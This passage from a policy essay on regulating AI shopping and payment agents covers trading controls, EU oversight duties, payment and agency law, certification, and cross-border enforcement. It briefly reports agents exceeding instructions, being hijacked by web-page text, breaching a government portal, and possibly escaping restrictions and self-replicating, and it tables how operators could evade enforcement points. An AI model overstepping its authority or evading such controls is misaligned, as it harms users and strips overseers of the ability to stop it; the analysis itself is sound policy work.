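The principles probably changed little. Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented from the proposal and asked whether it differed materially from the status quo, according to Mayer Brown's *CFTC Proposes New Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020). Morgan Lewis told clients in *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* that exchanges might not need any new controls. The CFTC also dropped the requirements for firms to test and monitor their systems, although the EU had made similar requirements law.

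A regulator that demanded the weights of AI models would probably face at least as much resistance, and would learn less. Nobody can tell by reading billions of numbers whether an agent will misread "the long weekend". The Market Access Rule avoids this problem because a broker can check a customer's orders without seeing the program that produced them. A regulator would learn more from test purchases and records of an agent's actions than from its weights, and developers have less reason to keep that information secret.

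### What the controls cost

The SEC estimated that an average broker would spend $51,000 to build or substantially upgrade the controls and about $47,000 a year to run them. Across all 1,375 brokers, running the controls would cost roughly $65 million a year. Two commenters thought the estimates were much too low and expected some firms to pay more than $1 million or $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its average was low because most brokers already had nearly everything they needed.

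Even so, $65 million is only about a seventh of what Knight lost in one morning. The comparison somewhat overstates the rule's value, because part of Knight's loss was a gain for whoever traded with it, so society as a whole lost less than $460 million.

It also leaves out the effects on speed and liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price. The SEC accepted that the checks would probably delay orders, reduce liquidity and raise trading costs, and that some smaller firms might have to trade less. It judged that the checks were worth these drawbacks but did not quantify them. The SEC made this forecast before the rule took effect, so it is weak evidence of the checks' actual effects.

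Delay should matter far less in shopping than in high-speed trading, where traders compete over millionths of a second and even a very quick check can lose them a trade. A family booking a hotel won't notice the 200 milliseconds that *AESP* allows for its checks.

### AI agents that trade

Some brokers, including Robinhood, now let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress asked the SEC how the law applies to this practice. They noted that brokers state in their disclosures that they do not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. Their questions included whether the SEC had required limits on funding or order size, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties.

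The Market Access Rule covers ordinary customers' orders as well as those of high-speed traders, and makes no exception for orders written by an AI model. The broker that sends an agent's order for 500 shares to the exchange must check it, even if the broker doesn't know why the agent placed the order. The rule's financial checks don't address the harder question of who is responsible when an agent makes poor investments while staying within every limit.

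Statements from American regulators have mostly applied existing rules or offered suggestions. In January 2026, FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, one of its executives. Ruppert warned that agents might exceed their authority and that people might struggle to trace the agents' decisions. Ruppert also listed agents that execute trades among the types brokers were beginning to explore, and noted that FINRA's rules still apply when firms use AI.

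By December, FINRA was suggesting stricter practices. The recommendations in its report for 2027 include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A broker that followed the last recommendation could use an agent to research shares but not to buy them. This restriction is a sensible starting point for a broker's own agents while the technology is new, but it would defeat the purpose of the accounts some brokers already offer to customers' agents.

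SEC Chairman Atkins has put more emphasis on leaving room for new technology. In his May 2026 *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he cited the agency's flexible treatment of electronic trading systems in the late 1990s as an example to follow. The history of naked access is a reason for some caution about this approach, because the SEC banned the practice only after several costly errors, when brokers' customers were already using it on a large scale.

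In Europe, ESMA expects firms to take account of trading signals from generative AI when setting their limits, and to be able to explain how AI affects their programs' decisions. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules.

### What carries over to shopping and procurement

The trading rules depend on features of financial markets that are often missing when an agent buys a holiday or a company's supplies.

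| Share trading | Shopping | Procurement by companies |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed broker handles every order sent to an exchange | A bank handles card payments, but usually sees only the shop and the total | An agent may order directly from a supplier, with payment weeks later |
| An order states the share, quantity and price in a standard form | Delivery, refunds and quality vary from shop to shop | The parties may negotiate each contract separately |
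| A current market price shows whether an order is absurd | Two hotel rooms are rarely identical | Prices are often private |
| The exchanges can halt trading in a share | Nobody can halt sales of a product in every shop | Nobody can halt dealings between all buyers and suppliers |

When an AI agent shops for someone, the closest equivalent to the broker is the bank or credential provider that releases the money. A law could require that company to offer limits on the amount and speed of payments and on duplicate payments, and to prevent the agent from changing them. A broker's credit limit protects against losses the customer can't pay, but a family also needs protection from losses it can afford, so users should be able to set lower limits than the bank would.

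Checks for absurd prices would be harder to copy. A broker can reject an order to buy a $20 share for $2,000, but a bank can't easily tell whether $480 is too much for a hotel room in June. A travel site with thousands of similar bookings could make a better guess, but it would have less reason to warn the customer if it earns a commission on the price.

Procurement has the largest gap, because a company can owe money long before it pays. Suppose an agent with a $50,000 budget orders $30,000 of parts from each of four suppliers, all on 30 days' credit. A bank that checks payments would see nothing wrong for a month, by which time the company may owe $120,000. The remedy is to count orders against the budget when the agent places them, as brokers must. A separate system could issue a numbered approval for each order and deduct the amount at once, and the company could tell suppliers to reject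 any order without a number. If a supplier accepts one anyway, whether the company must pay depends on the law.

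## Limits set by law for agents that buy and pay

Lawmakers can limit a buying agent in three ways. They can require a limit in advance, such as a stop button or an approval step. They can decide who bears the loss from a bad purchase, which gives that party a reason to set its own limits. Or they can have an independent body test the agent and certify how much autonomy it may have.

A requirement set in advance protects people who would never sue over a $60 ticket or change a default setting. The main objection is that it applies one rule to agents and users that differ widely. Rules that assign losses let whoever must pay choose the precautions, but a user who can't prove what they told the agent may get nothing. Certifying agents would give shops and banks information they can't easily gather themselves, but developers change their agents so often that a certificate could soon be out of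 date.

Most of the law that now applies to shopping agents assigns losses, and legislators wrote nearly all of it before such agents existed.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act limits "high-risk" AI systems in advance by requiring the provider, usually the developer, to design them so that people can oversee them while they run. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

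Article 14 requires human approval before an action only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For those systems, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An agent that books a whole holiday without approval could therefore comply, as long as somebody was able to stop it.

Even this duty will not apply to most shopping agents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive. The list includes judging a person's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, but not shopping. Shopping alone therefore doesn't make an agent high-risk, even if it spends a family's savings unsupervised. A system is classified by its purpose, and adding a human reviewer doesn't change its class, so a credit-scoring program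 can be high-risk even if it only advises a bank employee.

Some general assistants could fall under the duty by accident. Under the draft, if a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the whole system may count as high-risk. An assistant that books flights could then need a stop button because it can also screen job applicants, while a specialised flight-booking agent would not. Even then, Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and spending $2,300 on tickets for the wrong weekend does not fit easily into any of those categories.

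The draft guidelines are more useful for lending. If several AI components jointly influence a decision, the European Commission would classify them as one system. A bank with 200 credit components, like those in the Santander simulation, couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that each one does little. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

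Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky has questioned whether the Act's definition of an AI system covers agents' autonomous actions at all. The definition covers systems that produce outputs "such as" decisions that can influence virtual environments. An order on a website seems to fit, and the European Commission takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, though it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. The Commission also points to the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, which apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Those bans concern significant harm, so they would probably not help a family that lost two checked bags to the airline's agent.

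The oversight duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, partly because the technical standards were late. A system on the market by then will be exempt until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it.

### Guidance and statements elsewhere

Singapore addresses agents more directly. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and autonomy before using it, and to decide when a person must approve its actions, such as before an irreversible one. That would include buying a nonrefundable ticket. But the framework is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents, so it gives a family no right to approve a purchase first.

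American regulators have mostly explained who remains responsible. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). An airline couldn't expect the FTC to excuse a misleading offer because software wrote it. The remark is less helpful when the customer's agent made the mistake.

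Kaitlin Asrow, the acting head of New York's financial regulator, said in June that the regulator wants to preserve long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*). The regulator is still working out how those protections apply to agents, according to *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, a note on the speech by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie.

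| Rule or statement | Whom it binds | Is it binding? | What it requires before an agent acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 for listed uses | People must be able to override and stop the system |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody; it advises organisations that use agents | No | Organisations should limit the agent and choose approval points |
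| FTC chairman's remarks | Nobody beyond those whom existing law binds | No, though existing consumer law is | Nothing specific |
| New York regulator's speech | Nobody beyond those whom existing law binds | No, though existing protections are | Nothing specific |

None of these would make a developer ask the parent before buying the flights. Requiring approval every time would be a poor rule anyway, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. A speaker quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, similarly warns that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

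### When an American payment is unauthorised

In the United States, Regulation E implements a 1978 law on electronic payments and covers debit cards and transfers from consumers' bank accounts. Under it, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the customer makes it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. If a card is lost or stolen, the customer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of noticing, and usually at most $500 if they take longer. They can lose more if they don't report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it.

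These limits don't protect a customer who gave the other person access. If someone lends a friend a debit card to withdraw $50 and the friend takes $500, the cardholder is liable for the full $500 under the official interpretation of Regulation E. Once the cardholder tells the bank that the friend no longer has permission, any later withdrawal by the friend is unauthorised.

A rule about people is hard to apply to an AI agent. A court might treat the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the hacking law, and conclude that the parent made the payment. Or it might decide that the developer made the payment through the agent, in which case the parent had given the developer access. The parent bears the loss either way, even if the agent ignored a clear instruction.

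Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), an American law firm, considers an agent that buys 260 of an item when the customer wanted far fewer. The customer would struggle to show that they received no benefit. The firm also raises the possibility that the customer was tricked into giving the agent access by being led to believe it would never make such a purchase. That argument looks weak unless the developer knew its promises were false, because an agent can be unreliable without anyone having committed fraud.

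The customer has a better case if a thief hijacks the agent with text on a web page. The thief had no authority, the customer got nothing, and Regulation E already treats a payment as unauthorised when a thief obtains a card by fraud. The bank could still argue that the payment was made through access the customer had given the agent. Lawyers expect such disputes to test the limits of consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

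Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which caps the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use at $50. But a charge isn't unauthorised if the cardholder did something that made the person who charged the card appear to have permission. Giving an agent the card probably creates that appearance. Credit cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Someone who refuses a delivery of 260 kettles may therefore have grounds to dispute a credit card charge that they would lack with a debit card. This right probably wouldn't help the family, because the airline delivered the tickets that the agent ordered.

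### Payment authentication in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it. For most online payments, the bank must also confirm the payer's identity using two of the following: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The approval must apply to one amount and one payee, so if a hotel changes a €900 charge to €950, the approval is no longer valid.

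An agent can't provide a fingerprint, so this rule against theft also makes a person approve the payment. That check is limited, because the bank has to show the amount and the payee but not the travel dates. A parent could confirm €900 to the right hotel without noticing that the booking is for the wrong weekend.

Banks may skip the check for online payments of up to €30, until the payer has made five in a row or spent €100 since the last check. If an agent made 90 purchases of €20, the user would have to approve only about 15 of them. Banks may also skip the check for payees that the user has listed as trusted. Legislators and regulators designed these exceptions for people, but the exceptions resemble the rule that the approval model suggests, which is to ask the user only about large or unfamiliar purchases.

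The check doesn't apply to charges that a shop starts under an agreement the payer authenticated earlier, such as a subscription. If agents' purchases count as such charges, a user could approve an agreement once and let the agent buy under it for months. The payer has eight weeks to ask for a refund if the agreement named no exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. But a parent who allowed up to €2,600 for flights would find it hard to argue that a charge of €2,300 was unexpected.

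| What happened | Refund on a US debit card? | Refund on a US credit card? | Refund under EU payment rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the card details and uses them | Yes, less a capped share | Yes, less up to $50 | Yes, less up to €50, unless the user was grossly negligent |
| A web page tricks the agent into paying a thief | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, and harder if the user approved the payment |
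| The agent pays more than the user told it to | No | Probably not | Perhaps, if the user never consented to that payment |
| The agent stays under the cap but books the wrong weekend | No | No, unless the seller was also at fault | No, if the user consented to the payment |
| The agent pays after the user has told the bank to cut it off | Yes | Probably | Yes |

Payment law protects users fairly well from thieves but poorly from their own agents. In both the United States and Europe, the user usually bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending cap but disobeys its instructions.

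Other consumer laws sometimes make an agent's mistake easy to undo. Shoppers in the EU can return most goods they buy online within 14 days without giving a reason, so if an agent buys a €100 kettle in the wrong colour, the loss may be only the €8 it costs to send back. This right doesn't cover flights, or hotel rooms for particular dates. American law gives online shoppers no general right of this kind, but it requires airlines to let customers either hold a fare or cancel without penalty for 24 hours if they book directly at least a week before departure. A parent who checks the confirmation that evening could therefore still get out of a booking for the wrong weekend.

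### Making AI providers pay

In November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported the argument from a conference of The Clearing House, which runs payment systems for American banks.

This rule would make the party that can most easily prevent many of these errors bear the loss. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 bookings a month and gets the dates wrong in 1% of them, at an average loss of $150, so users lose $15,000 a month. A date check that costs the developer $4,000 a month and catches 40% of the errors would save users $6,000. A developer that has to pay for the errors will add the check, but one that doesn't may wait until enough customers complain.

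Wells Fargo has updated its terms to tell customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). The new terms may change little for customers who willingly gave an agent access, since Regulation E already leaves them with losses the agent causes. If a thief makes the payment, the bank can't rely on the terms, because customers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. The terms matter most in unclear cases, where they may discourage customers from making claims they could win. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting such losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

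A bank can reasonably resist paying because it often can't tell what the customer told the agent to do. The developer is a better candidate to pay because it can read the instruction, but it could also lose or reinterpret that record when a claim arrives.

Better records would help whichever party pays. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together national financial authorities, has drafted a practice on human oversight of AI. In a comment on the draft, Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the practice covers how a financial institution monitors its own agents but not consumers' payment rights. The firm wants institutions to keep records of what the consumer authorised when they deploy agents that make payments. Extending this duty to developers, and giving users a copy of the records, would also be worthwhile.

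Under the attorney's proposal, it is also hard to decide when an agent has exceeded an instruction. "Leave on 11 June" is easy to check, but "a hotel near the beach" is not, and a developer that had to refund every disappointing hotel would either raise its prices or have its agent ask the user about everything. A more workable rule would make developers pay only when an agent breaks a recorded instruction about a date, an item, a seller or a refund condition. The family would then bear the loss for the distant hotel unless the parent had specified a walking time.

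Ordinary negligence law might not produce this result. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne argues that if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm others, companies and users must ask whether negligence is an adequate framework. A careful developer whose agent still misreads one date in a thousand has arguably not been negligent, so the customer would bear the loss. The attorney's rule would make the developer pay even then, which is closer to strict liability.

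In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that the Trump administration has also embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety, which sets up conflicts over who pays.

### What agency law adds

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as travel agents and company buyers, and it assigns a similar loss in two steps. Suppose a parent tells a human travel agent to book flights only for 11 June, and the agent pays an airline $2,300 for flights on 18 June. If the parent's conduct gave the airline good reason to believe the agent had permission, the parent must honour the booking. The parent can then claim the loss from the travel agent, who disobeyed instructions.

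With an AI agent, the airline is still protected, but the parent has no obvious party to claim against. The software owns nothing, and its developer's terms may put the loss on the user. A court that applied only the part of agency law that protects sellers would therefore treat users worse than people who hire human agents. The New York attorney's proposal would fill this gap by making the developer answerable to the user, as a travel agent would be.

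Businesses that sell through software face a similar rule. After Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer, a tribunal held the airline liable. This doesn't mean that consumers should answer for their agents in the same way, because an airline chooses its chatbot, can test it on thousands of questions and profits from its sales, while a parent can do little testing before using an agent to book a holiday for the first time.

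In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026), a lawyer and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argue that applying agency law directly to AI agents is a mistake. Penalties and incentives designed for people, they point out, don't work on software. They instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, including how to set an agent's authority, how to stop it from misbehaving and what third parties know about it.

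They limit an agent's authority largely through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use the functions of another. If a travel site's API offers no way to buy a nonrefundable fare, an agent that uses the API can't buy one, however badly it misunderstands the parent. This limit is stronger than any penalty for a human agent. But it works only if the agent has to use the API, and Perplexity's Comet reached Amazon by clicking through the site's ordinary web pages.

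Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no good equivalent of agency law's duty of loyalty, which is similar to the duty Wagman proposes for agents' providers. They propose adding loyalty and the handling of conflicts of interest to the values that developers train into AI models. This would help with an agent that starts serving the wrong party, but it would do less about a developer that earns a commission when its agent books a worse hotel, because the developer also controls the training.

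They also suggest using explanations both to prevent mistakes and to sort them out afterwards. An agent might write, "I chose 18 June because you asked for the long weekend." The parent would be more likely to notice the error in that sentence than in a payment request for $2,300.

### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy and a certificate that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get a certificate, a developer would give an independent body a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The body would also run its own tests. If the agent passed, it would carry the certificate in a form that other developers and agents could read.

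A bank or shop could use these certificates to admit agents that ask before consequential actions and refuse those that never ask. It would not need to study every developer's product.

Feng and colleagues suggest three kinds of issuer: government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the evaluator METR, and companies. A government agency would have the clearest public mandate, but it might take months to test an agent that its developer updates every week. A company could work faster, but it would have a reason to be lenient if developers paid it and could switch to a competitor. A public body could reduce this problem by accrediting private testers and retesting a sample of the agents they pass.

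The certificate would apply only to one version of an agent in one setting. A new tool or environment could invalidate it, though minor updates might get a faster review. This is a serious problem for shopping agents because the web pages they read change constantly.

Testing also can't prove that an agent will always ask for approval when it should. If an agent fails to ask with probability f, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3% would pass 1,000 tests in a row about 5% of the time, so passing them doesn't rule out that rate. If a million purchases a month required approval, that agent would make about 3,000 of them without asking. It is safer to have the bank withhold payment until the user approves, and to certify that this control works, than to rely on the model's behaviour.

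A certificate also doesn't show how well an agent shops. A level 4 certificate would confirm only that the holiday agent asks before paying, and the agent could still pick the wrong weekend.

The EU has a small part of such a system. Its 2026 amendments created a category that includes "Agentic AI" for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Shopping isn't a high-risk use, so those bodies don't have to certify shopping agents.

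Certification could also favour large developers. If testing cost $200,000, a company with a million users would pay 20 cents per user, while one with a thousand would pay $200 per user. A public fund or a lower fee for agents with small spending caps would make it easier for new developers to enter the market.

### For and against public rules

Public authorities have a better claim than Visa or OpenAI to settle conflicts between users, merchants and developers. Citizens can vote out legislators who write a bad rule, and courts can strike the rule down, but shoppers have no vote on a card network's terms. Authorities can also protect people who never agreed to deal with an agent, such as suppliers facing three buyers' agents that have settled on the same low price. A minimum standard for all developers would protect careful ones from careless competitors, as the Market Access Rule did for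 brokers.

Rulemaking is slow, however. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its oversight duty for listed uses will apply 40 months later, more than a year after the launch of ChatGPT Wallet. Rules that assign losses stay applicable longer because they don't have to describe the technology. The 1978 payments law at least partly determines who bears losses from payments made by AI agents, though the result is often harsh for users.

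Regulators also know less about agents than developers do, but they can narrow the gap if they have the power to inspect them. The EU's AI Office can order access to AI systems, demand explanations and appoint outside experts for the companies it supervises directly under the amended Act. But the experts and companies that understand agents best may depend on the industry for their income, which makes it easier for developers to shape the rules in their favour. Publishing test results and funding consumer groups to hire their own experts would make this harder.

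Gaps in regulators' authority may be the hardest problem to fix. Financial officials "on opposite sides of the world" raised two concerns in November, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026): how to keep institutions accountable for agents they deploy, and how institutions can tell whether a customer's agent is authorized to move money. Bank supervisors are much better placed to deal with a bank's own agents than with a customer's, because their powers cover banks and the companies that work for them, and a customer's agent works for neither.

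In 2026, US federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to address it, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The omission may avoid a premature rule, but it also means each bank must decide alone whether to allow an agent and what to tell customers about losses.

Agents that move savings between banks can make an old rule ineffective without anyone breaking it. American law restricts weak banks from taking deposits through brokers, partly because such money tends to leave quickly. Suppose 50,000 households each let an agent move $10,000 to whichever bank pays the most interest. The agents could pull $500 million out of one bank in an afternoon. If each agent logs in as its customer, the receiving bank sees 50,000 ordinary depositors and has no reason to treat the money as brokered.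 Payment law allows the transfers because the customers authorized them, and the supervisor most concerned about the withdrawals may have no power over the company that built the agents.

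## Enforcing limits across borders

National rules are harder to enforce when the parties to a purchase are in different countries. Suppose a parent in France tells an agent to book a hotel in Thailand and to buy nothing nonrefundable. The agent's developer is American, its software runs on a server in Singapore, and a British company handles the payment. The agent pays $2,000 for a nonrefundable room, the family's plans change, and the hotel keeps the money. Three questions determine whether the parent can get it back:

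- Whose law applies?
- Which court or regulator can act?
- Whom can an order actually compel?

More than one country's law may apply. Under EU rules, consumers generally keep the protection of their home country's law when a foreign business targets customers there, so French law probably protects the parent against the developer. The rules make an exception for services that a business supplies entirely abroad, such as a hotel stay, so Thai law probably governs the booking.

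A French court could probably hear the claim against the developer, because EU rules also let consumers sue such a business where they live. But winning wouldn't by itself recover the $2,000. If the developer has money in a French bank, the court can have it seized. If not, the parent must ask an American court to recognise the French judgment, which would probably cost more than the room.

A regulator can also learn about a problem too late to act. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal in June, but the government heard about it only in September. A regulator that learned of an agent's bad purchase three months later could not stop the payment.

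Enforcing limits across borders depends on finding an enforcement point, a party within some state's reach whose cooperation the agent needs in order to act.

### Whose cooperation an agent needs

An agent's operator is whoever runs it, which may be the user, the developer or someone else. Operators can replace some enforcement points more easily than others.

| Enforcement point | What it can stop | How an operator could do without it | What else a block would stop |
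|---|---|---|---|
| User | Everything the agent does for that user | Run the agent for itself, with no separate user | The user's other purchases through the agent |
| Developer | Every copy on its own servers | Use a model with public weights | Purchases by the developer's other customers |
| Hosting company | Any program on its machines | Move to another host or buy hardware | Unrelated programs on the same server |
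| Merchant | Its own sales | Buy elsewhere | Orders from honest agents that look similar |
| Bank or card network | Payments from an account or card | Pay in digital money | Rent and bills paid from the same account |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers of its tokens from a frozen address | Hold money that no issuer can freeze | Payments by others who keep money at that address |
| Currency exchange | Swaps between digital and ordinary money | Use a laxer exchange, or never swap | Withdrawals by customers the exchange wrongly suspects |

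The hotel can fix the parent's problem most precisely by cancelling the booking and refunding the family, and a Thai authority could order it to. But to stop the agent from making such bookings anywhere, an authority acting through hotels would have to reach thousands of them. The developer can correct the agent everywhere at once. French regulators could threaten to shut the developer out of the French market, which would probably persuade one with two million French customers but not one with 200.

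An order to the user works best when the user gains from the harm, as does a traveller who reserves ten hotel rooms intending to cancel nine. It is pointless against a parent whose agent bought something against instructions, because the parent never wanted the purchase.

A hosting company knows little about what the programs on its machines buy, so it can't easily block only nonrefundable bookings. It can switch off the server, but if a clinic's appointment system runs on the same server, patients lose their appointments too. Switching it off might be justified to stop an agent from emptying bank accounts, but not to save a family $2,000.

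Banks and card networks are useful points for enforcing limits because they need licences and can refuse individual payments. An agent can avoid them by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. But the stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether can freeze tokens, and do so when sanctions authorities ask, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact. One order to an issuer can therefore freeze its tokens in a wallet anywhere in the world.

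This reach is also a reason for caution. If a payment service keeps 2,000 customers' tokens at one address, freezing that address stops all of them from spending those tokens. A freeze can also give the issuer's home country power over purchases that are legal where the buyer and seller live. Like a card network, the issuer normally sees only the payment, so it can't use a freeze to enforce a rule about refunds.

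A currency exchange matters only when someone wants to convert digital money to ordinary money or back, and operators can choose a lax one. If 20 exchanges each independently have a 90% chance of enforcing a rule, the chance that all of them enforce it is about 12%, and an operator needs only one that doesn't. Strict exchanges can reduce this problem by refusing money from lax ones, though they would also turn away some honest customers.

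The parties that are hardest to avoid often know the least about a purchase. It therefore makes sense to use freezes and shutdowns against theft and fraud, and to enforce rules about dates and refunds through the developer, the merchant and whoever releases the payment credential.

### Agents that hold their own money

A self-custody agent holds the keys to its own digital money, so it can spend that money without going through a bank or company. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes such a key as a "bearer asset", because whoever has it can spend the money. A company can tell its bank that an employee may no longer use an account, but if a court cancels a self-custody agent's authority, the blockchain will still accept payments signed with the agent's key.

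Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. A conventional platform can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a decentralised system has no party that can do either. Reputation offers little protection, because it suffers only after the harm is done and anonymous operators have no reputation at stake.

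American financial rules mostly don't cover an AI agent that earns stablecoins from other agents and spends them on computing without ever exchanging them for ordinary money. Since 2013, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, has treated businesses that exchange or administer digital money as money transmitters, but not people who only use it. As Allen and colleagues explain, regulation has therefore applied mainly where digital money is exchanged for ordinary money.

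Criminals already use stablecoins in a similar way. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, warned in March about transfers directly between self-held wallets. Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF targeted report on stablecoins and unhosted wallets* (2026) explains that stablecoins suit this purpose because they have a steady price and are easy to trade.

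Many self-custody agents can still be stopped, though. Suppose one has $3,000 in stablecoins and pays $200 a month for a server. If the issuer freezes the money, the agent loses the server at the end of the month unless someone else pays. A hotel will want a guest's name, and a shop needs a delivery address. The hardest agent to stop would buy only digital services, with money that no issuer can freeze, from sellers that don't check who is buying, but it would have far fewer sellers to choose from.

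Hosting companies' identity checks have been another obstacle. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which models could copy themselves on one machine and complete many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers. The models did not complete the whole process and struggled particularly with identity verification. This obstacle may not last. Citing October research by Anthropic, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that models may soon be able to replicate without access to data centres.

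Limits built into the blockchain, such as the spending caps and automatic halts that Allen and colleagues suggest, would help an honest operator whose agent malfunctions. But an operator who wants no limits will leave them out unless someone can compel their use, so the problem of enforcement remains.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is software on the Ethereum blockchain that pools many people's deposits, so outsiders can't easily tell who withdrew what. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned it because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024).

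The main statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The court held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others out. In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers permanently gave up control of the pool contracts, and since then nobody has been able to change them, remove them or stop anyone from using them. The court concluded that the contracts were not property, so the Treasury could not block them. It distinguished them from contracts that someone can still change, because developers can disconnect those.

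The sanctions on Tornado Cash did not stop the software. Its contracts kept running, and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. Law-abiding Americans had to stay away, including a plaintiff who had used it to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. But the sanctions may still have hindered criminals, because the software hides each user among the others. If the number of depositors falls from a thousand to five, an investigator has far fewer people to check. A government can sometimes weaken code it can't switch off by persuading honest people not to use it, though they lose privacy as a result.

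The ruling is narrow. It interprets a sanctions statute that Congress could amend, and it didn't protect the software's developers. American prosecutors charged two of them, and Dutch authorities arrested a third.

An AI agent with no evident operator will in most cases be less like the pool contracts than like the contracts that developers can disconnect, because someone can usually switch off its server or change its model. A person can also own its money, so the court's reasoning wouldn't protect the wallet. The Treasury might find it harder to prove that a foreigner has an interest in the money when nobody knows who is behind the agent. The court did not decide what would count as such an interest.

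The ruling matters more when agents put their own rules into contracts written in unchangeable code. If the three manufacturers' agents wrote their $80 price ceiling into such a contract, no court could edit it. A court that could identify the manufacturers could still order them to stop using the contract.

### Ooki DAO and an organisation without a legal owner

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members use digital tokens to vote on how shared software runs. Ooki DAO controlled software for making leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. The company bZeroX ran the software until August 2021, when it handed control to the token holders. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond regulators' reach.

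When the CFTC sued Ooki DAO, it couldn't find anyone to accept the complaint. According to Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, the agency posted the papers in the help chat box on the DAO's website and in its online forum, and the court accepted this as proper notice. Nobody appeared for the DAO, so it lost by default.

Judge Orrick of the Northern District of California held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023) that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that the Commission could sue. Its token holders controlled keys that could change the code, suspend trading and move funds. The court had jurisdiction over the DAO because it served American users, some token holders had voted from the United States, and the founders had promoted it there.

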